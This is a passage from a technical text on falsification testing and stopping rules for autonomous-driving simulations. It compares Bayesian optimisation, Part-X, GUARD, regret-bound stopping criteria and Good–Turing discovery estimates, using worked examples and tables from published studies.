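The estimates rest on an assumption about how strongly the values of two scenarios are related. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, use the common squared exponential form, which sets the correlation between two scenarios to

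c = exp(−½ × sum over all parameters of (difference / length scale)²)

The length scale says how far apart two scenarios must be in a parameter before their values become largely unrelated, and the program estimates it from the data. For a new scenario x, the model gives

mean = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

variance = s² − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation before any tests, y lists the observed values, K contains the covariances between the tests, and k contains those between x and the tests. Awasthi and colleagues set m to zero. With a single test, the formulas reduce to m + c(y − m) and s²(1 − c²).

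Suppose the tester starts with a mean m of 2 m, a standard deviation s of 1 m and a length scale of 0.2 in fog density, and her first test gives 0.8 m. If another scenario differs only by 0.1 in fog density, its correlation c with the first is 0.88, so its estimated mean is 0.94 m and its standard deviation is 0.47 m. If it differs by 0.6, c is 0.01, so the mean is still almost exactly 2 m and the standard deviation is still 1 m.

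An acquisition function turns these two numbers into a choice. The best-known one, expected improvement, calculates by how much a test would lower the lowest value on average, counting a test that doesn't lower it as zero:

expected improvement = (lowest value − mean) × Φ(z) + standard deviation × φ(z)

where z = (lowest value − mean) / standard deviation, Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The first term favours scenarios with a low mean, and the second favours uncertain ones. The program calculates the formula for many candidates, which costs almost nothing compared with a simulation, and runs the candidate with the highest score. It then adds the result to the data and refits the model.

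A simpler function uses only Φ(z), the probability of any improvement. The table compares the two when the lowest value so far is 0.8 m. In the second row, several more tests near the first have found nothing lower and have reduced the uncertainty there.

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Probability of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the low test, at first | 0.94 m | 0.47 m | 0.125 m | 38% |
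| Near the low test, later | 0.90 m | 0.10 m | 0.008 m | 16% |
| Far away | 1.99 m | 1.00 m | 0.058 m | 12% |

At first, both functions choose the nearby scenario. Later, expected improvement moves to the distant one, because a nearby test could gain only a few centimetres. Probability of improvement keeps choosing the nearby one, since it counts a gain of one centimetre as much as a gain of one metre. Adding a minimum gain to its formula makes it explore more.

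Around region A, the model's estimate is far from the true value, yet its standard deviation is small. Suppose two tests lie just outside the region, with fog densities 0.1 above and below its centre and the other parameters inside its windows. Both score 2 m. With the same settings, the model estimates 2 m at the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.17 m. The true value there is −0.5 m, which is 14 standard deviations lower. The length scale of 0.2 rules out such a sudden drop, so expected improvement gives the tester no reason to run a test there.

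If every test so far has scored 2 m, the mean is 2 m everywhere and only the uncertainty varies, so the search places the next test in the emptiest part of the cube. It then behaves much like the evenly spread sets discussed earlier, where 500 tests have at most a 50% chance of hitting region A.

A Bayesian search usually stops after a fixed number of tests. It can also stop when the expected improvement is small everywhere, but that expectation comes from the search's model and applies to the car only if the model fits. The model's assumptions need closer scrutiny if a stopping rule uses the probability that little improvement remains.

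### Two kinds of failure on a motorway

Awasthi and colleagues tested a planner that overtakes or follows a slower vehicle on a straight two-lane road. They varied the speeds of both vehicles and the initial distance between them. A full grid of 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 simulations showed two clusters of failures. In 56 scenarios the car left the road, and in 52 the planner found no valid solution even at the start.

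They measured failure by the car's largest sideways displacement and by the planner's status. Displacement rises gradually towards the first cluster as manoeuvres get more extreme. The planner's status is a discrete code, so it doesn't show when a test is close to failure. Displacement is misleading for the second cluster, because if a run never starts, the recorded value is the car's initial position, 1.75 m from the centre line, which looks harmless.

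Each search began with 15 Latin hypercube tests and ran until it had found at least one failure from each cluster or reached 150 simulations in total. The team repeated each combination of measure and acquisition function ten times. Probability of improvement missed a cluster in five of ten runs with displacement as the measure and in two of ten with the planner's status. In the plotted run with displacement, it found one failure and kept testing near it. Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the model and tests where that function is most extreme, found both clusters in every run and averaged fewer than 100 simulations with each measure.

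The paper compares these numbers with the 1,331 simulations of the full grid and concludes that Bayesian optimisation is far more efficient. Random sampling is a stronger baseline than the full grid. The clusters make up 3.9% and 4.2% of the grid, so drawing grid points at random would find both after 37 simulations on average, and 150 random draws would miss at least one cluster only 0.4% of the time. An average below 100 therefore does not show an advantage over random sampling, and missing a cluster in half of the runs is much worse than random sampling would do.

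With six parameters, the clusters made up 31% and 3.6% of a grid of 19,800 scenarios. Random sampling would need about 28 simulations on average to find both. One run guided by displacement needed 472, and random sampling would take that long less than once in ten million attempts. The run had concentrated on the large cluster because displacement was highest there. When the team alternated between the two measures, the number of simulations needed to find the smaller cluster fell and varied less.

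The early stopping rule can't be used in ordinary testing because it relied on the team knowing from the grid that there were two clusters to find. A tester who didn't know the number of clusters would have needed another reason to stop, and would still have had plenty of failures to report in the runs that missed a cluster.

### Budgets set in hours

A fixed budget is the most common stopping condition, and the easiest to check if it counts tests. Sorokin and colleagues set the budgets for *SimFusion* in hours, based on preliminary runs and best practices. They gave 3 hours to the emergency-braking scenario, 2.5 to one in which another car cuts in, and 6 to a motorway scenario with about ten parameters.

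*SimFusion* combines two simulators. The accurate one models sensors and physics in detail, while the fast one gives the driving software the true positions of other road users and simplifies the car's motion. The team first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and trained classifiers to predict whether the two would agree on pass or fail. During the search, NSGA-II generates scenarios. Each scenario goes to the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement exceeds 0.8, and otherwise to the accurate one.

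In the braking scenario, the methods ran very different numbers of tests in three hours. The figures below are averages over six runs, and the failures are those that the accurate simulator confirmed. The surrogate method predicts the outcome of a scenario and skips the simulation if the prediction looks reliable.

| Method | Tests in 3 hours | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 663 | 17 |
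| Accurate simulator only | 360 | 76 |
| Surrogate model | 310 | 164 |
| SimFusion | 410 | 247 |

On the motorway, six hours with the accurate simulator allowed only 60 to 90 tests. With a population of ten, that is six to nine populations, which gives a genetic search little time to evolve better tests. A faster computer would have run more tests in the same time, so judging how thoroughly the experiment searched requires the number of tests, the simulator that ran each one, and the search settings, rather than the hours. The paper's settings are unclear because, for the braking scenario, its table gives a mutation rate of 0.33 and a crossover rate of 0.6, while its text gives 0.2 and 0.8.

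The team also grouped the failures by features such as the smallest distance and the speed, and calculated the share of groups each method found. In the braking scenario, *SimFusion* found 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the accurate simulator alone. The groups came from the failures these methods found, so a kind of failure they all missed doesn't lower the score. All the methods chose scenarios with NSGA-II, not at random, so the experiment doesn't show how many groups random testing would have found.

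The team reran a sample of braking scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, and 20% failed in the accurate one. If a search with this set-up had found no failures, its tests in the fast simulator would therefore have been weak evidence that the car was safe in the scenarios they covered.

### Restarts, diversity and random tests

An adaptive search that has converged on one defect can restart elsewhere. In the pedestrian example, a new cross-entropy search would probably find the slope around region B again, so restarting helps find region A mainly because each search begins with a round of uniform tests. Four searches run 2,000 uniform tests in total, which have an 86% probability of hitting region A. The later rounds add almost nothing to that probability.

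BEACON takes the best five of 20 tests and sets up a search zone that extends one standard deviation either side of their mean in each parameter. Bayesian optimisation then chooses 20 more tests inside the zone, and the best five of those define the next zone. If those five are spread evenly over the old zone, the new zone is 0.58 times as wide in each parameter, which with five parameters leaves 6% of the volume. After two zones without a lower robustness value, BEACON ends the local search and restarts in an unexplored part of the space. This is a better response to lack of progress than ending the whole search.

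Yancosek and Baheri compared BEACON with ordinary Bayesian optimisation and CMA-ES on five simulated control systems, with budgets from 100 to 500 simulations and 150 repetitions per budget. On a controller that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground, BEACON had a violation rate of 89.9% with 100 simulations, and Bayesian optimisation had 77.3%. CMA-ES reached 53.9% and used 6,442 simulations on average. On an automatic transmission with 500 simulations, Bayesian optimisation had the higher rate, 85.7% against BEACON's 74.6%. On an air–fuel controller, the rates for all three methods stayed between 15% and 17%.

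The paper gives the number of simulations per violation as the reciprocal of the violation rate, so the rate is evidently the share of simulations that failed. This makes it a poor test of the restarts, because a search that left region B to look for other defects would score lower than a cross-entropy search in its fourth round on region B, which would score almost 100%. Yancosek and Baheri also note that their method assumes a smooth robustness function and may do worse when the function jumps, as it does at the edge of region A.

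Diversity terms keep a search from concentrating in one part of the parameter space. In their parking experiment, Sorokin and colleagues added a third measure to NSGA-II that rewards scenarios far from an archive of earlier ones. They also replaced the most dominated scenarios in every generation with random ones. Across their two case studies, these changes closed an average of 52.1% of the gap in failure coverage between NSGA-II and random search, but the modified search never did better than random search.

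Sometimes a search can use a measure that changes gradually before a failure instead of one that jumps when the failure occurs. If the detector's confidence score falls gradually as fog thickens, a search that minimises the score can approach region A from outside, even though the gap stays at 2 m until the detector fails. The search needs access to the detector's internal output, and the score helps only if it starts to fall before the detector misses someone.

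Mixing in random tests needs no such access. Suppose the tester reserves half of her tests for scenarios drawn uniformly, regardless of what the adaptive half has found. She then needs 5,990 tests in total for a 95% chance of hitting region A, twice as many as with random testing alone. Finding region B also takes twice as many tests as with the adaptive search alone, but that is still about 3,000 instead of 100,000. If she reserved only a tenth for random tests, the adaptive search would slow down only a little, but she would need 29,950 tests for the same chance of hitting region A.

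If all 5,990 tests pass, the tester can use the 2,995 uniformly random ones to claim with 95% confidence that failures occupy less than 0.001 of the parameter space. The adaptive half can't support that claim. To make it, she has to decide on the split before testing and record which half each test belongs to.

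## Stopping rules based on a fitted model

When half of the tests are reserved for random sampling, the adaptive half isn't used to estimate whether the search missed any failures. A fitted model can use those tests. The tester can use the Gaussian process from a Bayesian search to calculate the probability that a failure remains undiscovered, and stop when it is small enough. This probability is accurate if the car's robustness function resembles a function drawn from the model, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

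### Stopping when a lower value is unlikely

*Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) gives a rule of this kind for optimisation in general. The regret of a point is the difference between its value and the best value anywhere. The search stops once it has a point whose regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the model.

In falsification, the best value is the lowest robustness value. Suppose the tester has chosen ε = 0.25 m and δ = 0.05, and the lowest value found when the rule ends the search is 0.3 m. The model then gives a probability of at least 95% that no scenario scores below 0.05 m, and so that no failure exists. The same reasoning works whenever the lowest observed value exceeds ε. If it lies between zero and ε, the rule can end the search without establishing whether the car ever fails.

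No simple formula gives this probability, so Wilson estimates it. The program draws a complete function from the model, consistent with the tests so far, and uses a numerical optimiser to check whether any point beats the chosen one by more than ε. It repeats this and calculates the share of draws in which no point does. Wilson splits δ equally between the risk, under the model, that the chosen point isn't good enough and the risk that the random draws give a wrong estimate. With δ = 0.05, the program keeps drawing until it can determine whether the true share is above or below 97.5%. The draws take computing time but no runs of the driving simulator.

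Wilson points out that the method works for any condition a program can simulate. A tester who cares only about failures can therefore drop ε and count the drawn functions that stay above zero everywhere. In the example, this condition is easier to meet, because a function that stays above 0.05 m also stays above zero.

How soon either version stops depends heavily on the length scale. With the squared exponential form, a single test reduces the model's standard deviation by at least half within 0.54 length scales. If the length scale is 0.2 in every parameter, 500 tests achieve this reduction in less than 4% of the five-dimensional cube, ignoring the combined effect of nearby tests. One test in the middle of the cube achieves it in 23% of the cube if the length scale is 1. The search will therefore stop too early if the length scale is overestimated.

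When Wilson drew the test functions from a known model, so that the assumptions held, the rule met its 95% target in all six settings, with success rates from 96% to 100%. The median search stopped after 17 or 23 tests with two parameters, depending on the noise, and after 134 or 235 with six. Wilson also noticed that the search strategy seemed better at finding good solutions than at verifying them, and a falsification search that finds no failures needs that verification.

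### Fitting the model to the same tests

In practice nobody knows the length scales and the variance, so the program estimates them from the tests it has run. With four parameters, this lowered the success rate of Wilson's rule to 88% and 92%. On Hartmann-6, a standard test function with six parameters, a third of the searches overestimated the smoothness and settled in a local minimum of −3.20 instead of the global minimum of −3.32. Wilson remarks that these searches would have succeeded with a slightly larger ε, but an error of this size can make the rule miss a failure when the minimum is near the pass mark. If the function were shifted upwards so that the local minimum lay at 0.11, the rule with ε = 0.1 would rule out failures, although the true minimum would be −0.01, below a pass mark of 0.

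Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, tested Wilson's rule again and proposed another. Their rule applies to a search that always picks the scenario with the most extreme plausible value, which for falsification is the lowest value of the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is tiny even there, no other scenario can be much lower, so the search can stop. They tightened an earlier bound on the remaining regret by about 30%, but it is still cautious, with a multiple of about 10 in one of their examples.

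The table shows their results on functions drawn from Gaussian processes, again with a target of 95%. Each pair of numbers gives the results at two noise levels, with 50 searches per level.

| Model settings | Parameters | Wilson's rule: success | Average tests | Wang and colleagues' rule: success | Average tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 2 | 98%, 94% | 6, 7 | 100%, 100% | 77, 115 |
| Known | 6 | 96%, 92% | 14, 16 | 100%, 100% | 483, 510 |
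| Fitted | 2 | 88%, 86% | 6, 6 | 94%, 92% | 29, 38 |
| Fitted | 6 | 20%, 18% | 8, 8 | 72%, 60% | 124, 80 |

With six parameters and known settings, the new rule saved almost no tests because the budget was 512. When the program had to fit the settings, neither rule came near 95% with six parameters. Wilson's rule typically ended a search after eight tests, including the five that began it. A model with six length scales (one per parameter), a mean and a variance has eight numbers to estimate, as many as there were tests. Some errors in the model do less damage. Wang and colleagues report that their own rule succeeded in all 200 runs where they gave the model the wrong kind of smoothness.

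The pedestrian example shows how a fit can go wrong. If the tester starts with 20 random tests, there is a 52% chance that every one scores exactly 2 m, because region A and the slope around region B together fill only 3.2% of the cube. In that case, the best-fitting variance is zero because all 20 values are identical. Every function drawn from the model is flat at 2 m, so the rule stops the search at once with both defects undiscovered.

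Wilson recommends starting from priors that favour short length scales and large variances, or averaging over many possible settings instead of picking the best fit. Wang and colleagues describe an extension by He and colleagues (2025) that averages only over the parameters of the model's mean. These precautions delay stopping by an amount that depends on the prior.

### From the simulator's worst case to the real system

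Akella, Rosolia and Ames (2021), in *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems*, turn a similar stopping rule into a statement about safety. Their search also picks the most extreme plausible scenario, and it stops when the regret bound there falls to a chosen tolerance α. Rewritten for robustness values, the result is

lowest value anywhere ≥ last measured value − α − c

with probability at least

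(1 − R/(c√(2π)) × exp(−c²/(2R²))) × (1 − δ)

R describes the size of the random noise in a measurement, and c is an allowance for that noise. With R = 0.05 m, c = 0.15 m, α = 0.1 m and δ = 0.05, the probability is 94.9%. The tester could then rule out failures if the last measured value was above 0.25 m.

The theorem requires a known upper limit B on the function's norm, which measures how strongly the function varies relative to the kernel. B has the same role as L in the Lipschitz argument and is just as hard to obtain from the tests. A function that jumps has no finite B under the usual smooth kernels. The regret bound is at least 2B times the model's standard deviation. With B = 10 and α = 0.1 m, that standard deviation must fall to 0.005 or lower before the search can stop.

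Even a correct bound applies only to the simulated car. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (Akella, Rosolia and colleagues, 2020) shows when the bound also applies to the real car. The result requires a limit on the simulator's error that holds with a known probability in every scenario. For example, if the simulated gap to the pedestrian has a 95% probability of staying within 0.4 m of the real gap throughout a run, and the lowest simulated robustness value is at least 0.4 m, then the real car is guaranteed to meet the requirement with at least 95% probability in each scenario.

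This step still works when the detector's output jumps, because it depends on how the robustness value changes with the car's motion, not with fog. The limit on the simulator's error is harder to establish. In one scenario that Fremont and colleagues tested on a track, the smallest distance was 3.9 m shorter than in simulation. Akella and colleagues applied the first method to a Segway that had to avoid obstacles. For the 2021 version, they used a noisier copy of the Segway simulator in place of a real system and report that the bounds held.

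### One round of Part-X

Once the search has found a failure, a bound on the minimum is no longer useful, and the tester may want to know where else the car fails and how much of the space is safe. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) divides the space into boxes, each with its own Gaussian process, and labels each box satisfying, violating or undecided.

Each round begins by cutting every undecided box in half along a randomly chosen parameter. Each half keeps the tests that already lie in it. If a half has fewer than, say, ten tests, the program adds more by Latin hypercube sampling. It then fits a model to each half and runs ten more tests there one at a time, each where the expected improvement is highest.

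The program then classifies the box. It picks many random points inside and calculates the mean plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations at each, which requires no further simulation. It records the lowest lower value and the highest upper value, repeats this with new points, averages the results and allows a margin for the variation between repeats. The box is satisfying if the lowest value is above zero and violating if the highest is below zero. Otherwise it stays undecided, and the next round cuts it again. For example, if the lowest value in a box comes from a point with a mean of 0.8 m and a standard deviation of 0.3 m, that value is 0.21 m and the box is satisfying. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the value is −0.18 m and the box is undecided.

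In every round, the search also runs a fixed number of extra tests, 100 in total in the experiments, across the satisfying and violating boxes. Most go to boxes where the model gives failure a high probability. If the new results bring the range back across zero, the box becomes undecided again. The search stops cutting a box once it reaches a minimum size, which was a thousandth of each parameter's range in the experiments. The search ends when no box is left to cut or the budget runs out.

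Part-X then estimates the failure volume, either by adding up the volumes of the violating boxes (and the undecided ones, for a cautious estimate) or by using the local models to find the share of the space where predicted robustness is negative. It can also label boxes using only the tests from someone else's search, so an outside assessor could apply it to a developer's results.

### Part-X on test functions and an F-16

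Pedrielli and colleagues first ran Part-X on three mathematical functions with known formulas, using 5,000 tests per search and 50 searches per function. The volumes estimated from the local models were within 1% of those estimated from a large random sample for two functions and 4% higher for the third. The total volume of the violating and undecided boxes was much larger, about four times the sampled volume in the worst case, because many boxes on the border were still undecided.

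They then tested the system that keeps a simulated F-16 from hitting the ground. They varied the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and required the altitude to stay above zero for 15 seconds. Raising the starting altitude made failures rarer. Each row below covers 50 Part-X searches, each with a budget of 5,000 tests, and 50 searches by uniform random sampling.

| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X searches that found a failure | Uniform searches that found a failure | Failure volume estimated by Part-X (per million) | Lowest value in Part-X tests (ft) |
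|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 687 | −38.5 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 | −0.45 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 4.2 | −0.25 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 0.06 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 11.6 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 |

The uniform searches must have been much longer than 5,000 tests. At 2,338 ft, uniform sampling estimated the failure volume at 2.3 per million, and 5,000 random tests would find a failure that rare in only about 1% of searches. Finding one in 15 of 50 searches takes roughly 150,000 tests per search. Part-X's advantage is therefore much larger than 35 to 15. The lowest altitude in a run apparently changes gradually with the three angles, so these failures resemble region B, where a slope leads down to the failure.

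The estimated volumes are less informative when failures are very rare. At 2,338.4 ft, where failures existed but 46 searches found none, the estimate was 3.3 per million, with a 95% interval from 0 to 9.3. At 2,338.5 ft, where neither method found any failure, the estimate was almost the same, at 3.1 with an interval from 0 to 8.8. When no failure has been found, Pedrielli and colleagues regard an interval that includes zero as inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether to accept the risk or continue testing. They calculated the intervals from the differences between 50 searches (250,000 tests), so a tester with a single search of 5,000 tests can't calculate them this way. Requiring more certainty from the model didn't help either, because the 50%, 95% and 99% settings all gave the same volumes.

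Part-X also comes with a theoretical guarantee, a lower bound on the probability that the mislabelled volume stays within a tolerance. The bound multiplies one factor for every box,

1 − (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1)/n

where n is the number of tests in the box, α is a significance level and p is a probability taken from the model. Even in the most favourable case, p = 1, a box with 20 tests and α = 0.05 has a factor of only 0.50. Ten such boxes bring the guarantee down to 0.1%. If 5,000 tests were spread equally over 20 boxes, it would be 29%. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

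In the pedestrian cube, Part-X would probably find region B and miss region A. In the half of the cube with sun elevations above 0.5, every scenario scores 2 m except those in region A, which fills 0.2% of that half. Twenty tests placed there without knowledge of the region have at most a 4% chance of hitting it. If they all score 2 m, the fitted variance is zero and Part-X classifies this half as satisfying after 20 tests. In later rounds, Part-X places extra tests where the model gives failure a high probability, so this half would receive hardly any, apart from a share of any budget left at the end.

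### GUARD and the border between pass and fail

Tu, Suo and colleagues, in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2023 paper from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, use one Gaussian process for the whole space. Their method, GUARD, calculates for each scenario

probability of passing = Φ((mean − pass mark) / standard deviation)

and labels the scenario a pass if this is at least α. It labels the scenario a failure if the probability of failing is at least α, and unknown otherwise. The main results use α = 0.7, which is lenient. A scenario with an estimated margin of 0.2 m counts as a pass even if the standard deviation is 0.38 m.

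GUARD concentrates its tests on the border between passing and failing, an approach called level-set estimation. After 200 tests in the places where the model is most uncertain, it picks the scenario with the highest value of

0.5 × standard deviation − |mean − pass mark|

With a pass mark of zero, a scenario with a mean of 0.2 m and a standard deviation of 0.4 m scores 0. One with a mean of 2 m and a standard deviation of 1 m scores −1.5, so the search tests it later. This order makes sense for drawing the border accurately, because another test deep inside a safe area rarely changes a label. But it also directs tests away from region A, which lies in an area that looks safe.

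Tu and colleagues tested a motion planner in ten logical scenarios, such as cut-ins and motorway merges, with five parameters each. The planner had to stay at least 1 m away from other vehicles. Each method had 1,000 tests, and the team compared the method's labels with reference results at 20,000 random points. Coverage in the table is the share of the parameter space that a method labelled as pass or fail.

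| Method | Coverage | Failing scenarios labelled as failures | "Pass" labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Three-way combinations | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| HiddenGems (level sets on a grid) | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Conformal inference | 89.6% | 16.6% | 23.8% |

GUARD was clearly the best of these. The others also did well with one or two parameters, but they label whole bins or boxes at once, and 1,000 tests are only enough for coarse ones when there are five parameters.

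GUARD runs for a fixed number of tests, but a tester could easily make it stop when the unknown share drops below, say, 6%. In this experiment, about one in 17 of the scenarios labelled safe would have been unsafe at that point. The three-way method would have labelled nearly the same share of the space, but passed more than three times as many unsafe scenarios. The share of the space that a model has labelled therefore can't serve as a stopping rule without separate evidence that the labels are right.

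### Partitions without a Gaussian process

Conformal inference avoids the assumption that the function is a draw from a model. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) use it to label boxes as safe or unsafe, and they split the boxes they can't label. In the simplest version, the tester fits any surrogate model to some of the tests in a box, then measures its errors on 99 other tests drawn at random from the same box. The error on one more random test is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the chance that it is the largest is at most 1%. If the lowest prediction in the box exceeds the largest of the 99 errors, she labels the box safe. The probability that she labels the box safe and the next random scenario fails is at most 1%, however rough the function is.

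The 1% applies to a random scenario, though, not to the worst one. Without any surrogate, the chance that 99 random tests pass and the next one fails is also at most 1%. The surrogate therefore adds a margin in metres but no stronger evidence that failures are rare. Pedrielli and colleagues also note that the tester has to fix the sampling distribution in advance, which can affect how well the method works.

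Hungar's guaranteed criticality coverage has the more demanding aim of choosing tests so that no critical scenario between them is missed. Guaranteeing this for every scenario requires assuming a limit on how fast criticality can change from one scenario to the next, so the method faces the same difficulty at the edge of region A as the Lipschitz argument.

### Jumps and the choice of kernel

A jump in the detector's behaviour is a problem for all the Gaussian-process rules. In the earlier example with two tests just outside region A, the true value at the centre of A was 14 standard deviations below the model's estimate. Wilson's program would practically never draw a function that low, and both Part-X and GUARD would label the centre safe. Making δ smaller or α larger wouldn't help, because the failure's probability under the model is far below any level a tester would choose.

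The experiment with GUARD didn't test this case. Running 1,000 tests for every method, scenario and repeat would have taken too many simulations, so Tu and colleagues simulated each scenario once on a fine grid and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. Interpolation turns a jump into a slope as wide as the grid spacing, and a failure region that falls between grid points disappears. The planner also failed in a large part of the space, 18.5% by GUARD's estimate, which is 185 times the volume of region A. Tu and colleagues list the need for a smooth safety measure as one of the method's limitations.

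The choice of kernel matters even without jumps. GUARD models each of its five parameters with a separate kernel and multiplies the kernels. When Tu and colleagues added them instead, wrong passes rose from 5.9% to 21.0% and the share of failures found dropped from 58.9% to 23.6%. Coverage fell only from 94.3% to 90.4%, so a tester watching coverage would hardly have noticed the problem.

### Checking the model with other tests

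Local models, such as those in Part-X, handle functions that behave differently in different regions. They can use a long length scale in a box where the function varies slowly and a short one in a box near an abrupt change. An abrupt change along the boundary of a box doesn't harm the fit. The proofs for Part-X require the function to be smooth only within each part of some partition of the space. But the locations of those parts are unknown, and the program can't detect an abrupt change until it has tests on both sides. The proofs also assume that the hyperparameters of each Gaussian process are known, whereas the program estimates them from the tests in the box. With a few dozen tests per box, those estimates are less reliable than those from a single model fitted to all the tests.

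A more direct check is to compare the model's predictions with the results of 100 random tests that were kept out of the fit. About 95 results should lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the model's predicted mean. If only 80 do, the tester can widen the standard deviations until 95 do and apply the stopping rule again. This corrects a model that is overconfident in general, for instance because its length scales are too long. The held-back tests must be random because the search's own tests cluster where the values are low, so they would only check the model's predictions there. Even random held-back tests would probably miss a rare jump, since 100 of them have only a 9.5% chance of hitting region A.

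To check the labels themselves, she can draw a separate random sample from the part of the space that the model labels safe. The zero-failure bound then applies to that part, however accurate the model is. If one in 17 "safe" scenarios fails, as happened on average with GUARD, 50 random tests, a twentieth of GUARD's budget, have a 95% chance of finding a failure. To claim with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the safe part fails, she needs 2,995 tests without a failure, the same number as for the whole cube without a model. She must finalize the labels before drawing the sample. If a test fails, she has a new counterexample and needs a fresh sample to check the corrected labels.

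## Stopping when new findings become rare

A tester can also judge how much a search has missed, without predicting robustness values, by watching how often it still finds new kinds of behaviour. Ecologists similarly estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. If many species appear only once in the catch, there are probably others they haven't caught.

### The Good–Turing estimate

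Suppose the pedestrian tester sorts her runs into kinds by what the car did: when it detected the pedestrian, how hard it braked and how much room was left. She runs 4,000 random tests, and 12 kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised while breaking Enigma codes, is

chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / tests = 12/4,000 = 0.003

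If any one of the 4,000 tests had come last, it would have shown something new only if none of the other 3,999 was of the same kind. This is true of exactly 12 tests. The tests are independent draws from the same distribution, so each was equally likely to come last. The share 12/4,000 therefore estimates how often a test that follows 3,999 others shows something new.

Let pᵢ be the probability that a random test is of kind i. After n tests, the estimate averages the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) over all kinds, while the true chance that the next test is of a new kind averages the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n. Each term in the second sum is 1 − pᵢ times the matching term in the first. That factor is close to 1 for any kind rare enough to have been missed, so the estimate is only slightly too high on average.

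The estimate is imprecise because twelve is a small count. If six kinds appeared exactly twice, the usual approximation gives a standard error of √(12 + 2 × 6)/4,000 ≈ 0.0012 and a 95% interval from about 0.0006 to 0.0054.

### Software testing as species discovery

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, turned this idea into a general framework for software testing. Each test corresponds to an animal in the catch, and each kind of program behaviour to a species. The framework also borrows an estimate of how many kinds remain unseen. With f₁ kinds seen once and f₂ seen twice, there are at least about f₁²/(2f₂) more, which comes to 144/12 = 12 in the example. A further formula predicts how the chance of a discovery falls if she continues:

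chance after m more tests ≈ (f₁/n) × (n f₀/(n f₀ + f₁))^(m+1)

where f₀ is the estimated number of unseen kinds. The tester would need about 2,800 more tests to halve her 0.003.

If no test has failed and no kind includes both failing and passing runs, every failing kind is still unseen, so the chance that the next test shows a new kind is an upper bound on the chance that it fails. Böhme argues that residual risk, the chance that the next test reveals an undiscovered error, is easier to estimate accurately with information about kinds than from failure counts alone. In the example this information doesn't help, because 4,000 random passes already limit the failure volume to 0.00075 at 95% confidence, a quarter of the Good–Turing figure. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether further testing is worthwhile.

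Böhme developed the framework for fuzzing, in which a program generates many inputs for another program and checks whether they crash it. He ran the fuzzer AFL on an image library and counted each path through the code as a kind. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared once, giving a discovery probability of 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was 0.8 in a million. AFL also displays the time since the last discovery, which fell from 18 minutes at the 12-hour check to 31 seconds at the 24-hour check, even though new paths had become about nine times rarer.

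He then ran AFL ten times for 100 hours on each of six programs. For a JSON parser, he estimated that AFL had found 98.7% of the reachable paths after six hours. It had found 2,612 paths by then and found only 53 more in the next 94 hours. For an XML parser, the estimate after 48 hours implied a total of about 9,900 paths, but longer runs found an average of 10,846 after 800 hours. AFL's own stopping rule, which ends a search after a full cycle through its stored inputs without a new path, would have ended the search too early for one program and too late for another.

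### A stopping rule for driving tests

*WM-Cov* applies similar reasoning to generative simulators, which create the traffic or the camera images in response to the car's driving. Some of the dangerous events in these simulators are artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a disconnected road on the map. WM-Cov checks each run before counting it. It rejects artefacts and runs that lack the requested conditions, such as a daytime scene when the tester asked for a rainy night, and it counts repeated failures of the same type once. A search may stop when

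- coverage by valid runs has grown by less than a set amount over a recent window of runs,
- the number of new valid failure types in that window is below a set limit,
- the uncertainty interval for the failure probability is narrower than a set width,
- the share of artefacts is below a threshold, and
- no required bin is empty.

The strength of the evidence from this rule depends on the window and the tolerances, all of which the tester chooses. If she requires 100 runs without a new failure type, a search with a 1% chance of finding one in each run will still meet that requirement 37% of the time. The interval can require more runs. If the tests are random and none fail, it takes 299 runs to bring the interval's upper end below 0.01 at 95% confidence.

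The evaluation first showed how much the validity check matters, since 690 of the 1,219 events from a traffic simulator were artefacts. When the team selected 100 events for coverage alone, they got 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts or otherwise invalid events. WM-Cov's selection, which also rewards risk and realism and penalises artefacts and repetition, produced 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with almost the same coverage. This result depends on the labels being right, because the selection penalises events already labelled as artefacts.

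The team also requested 360 runs from DriveArena, a simulator that generates camera images, using two driving systems. Only 304 runs were complete. One driving system gave no responses in one group of 15 requests. Counting those requests as tests without new findings would have made the search look closer to finished than it was.

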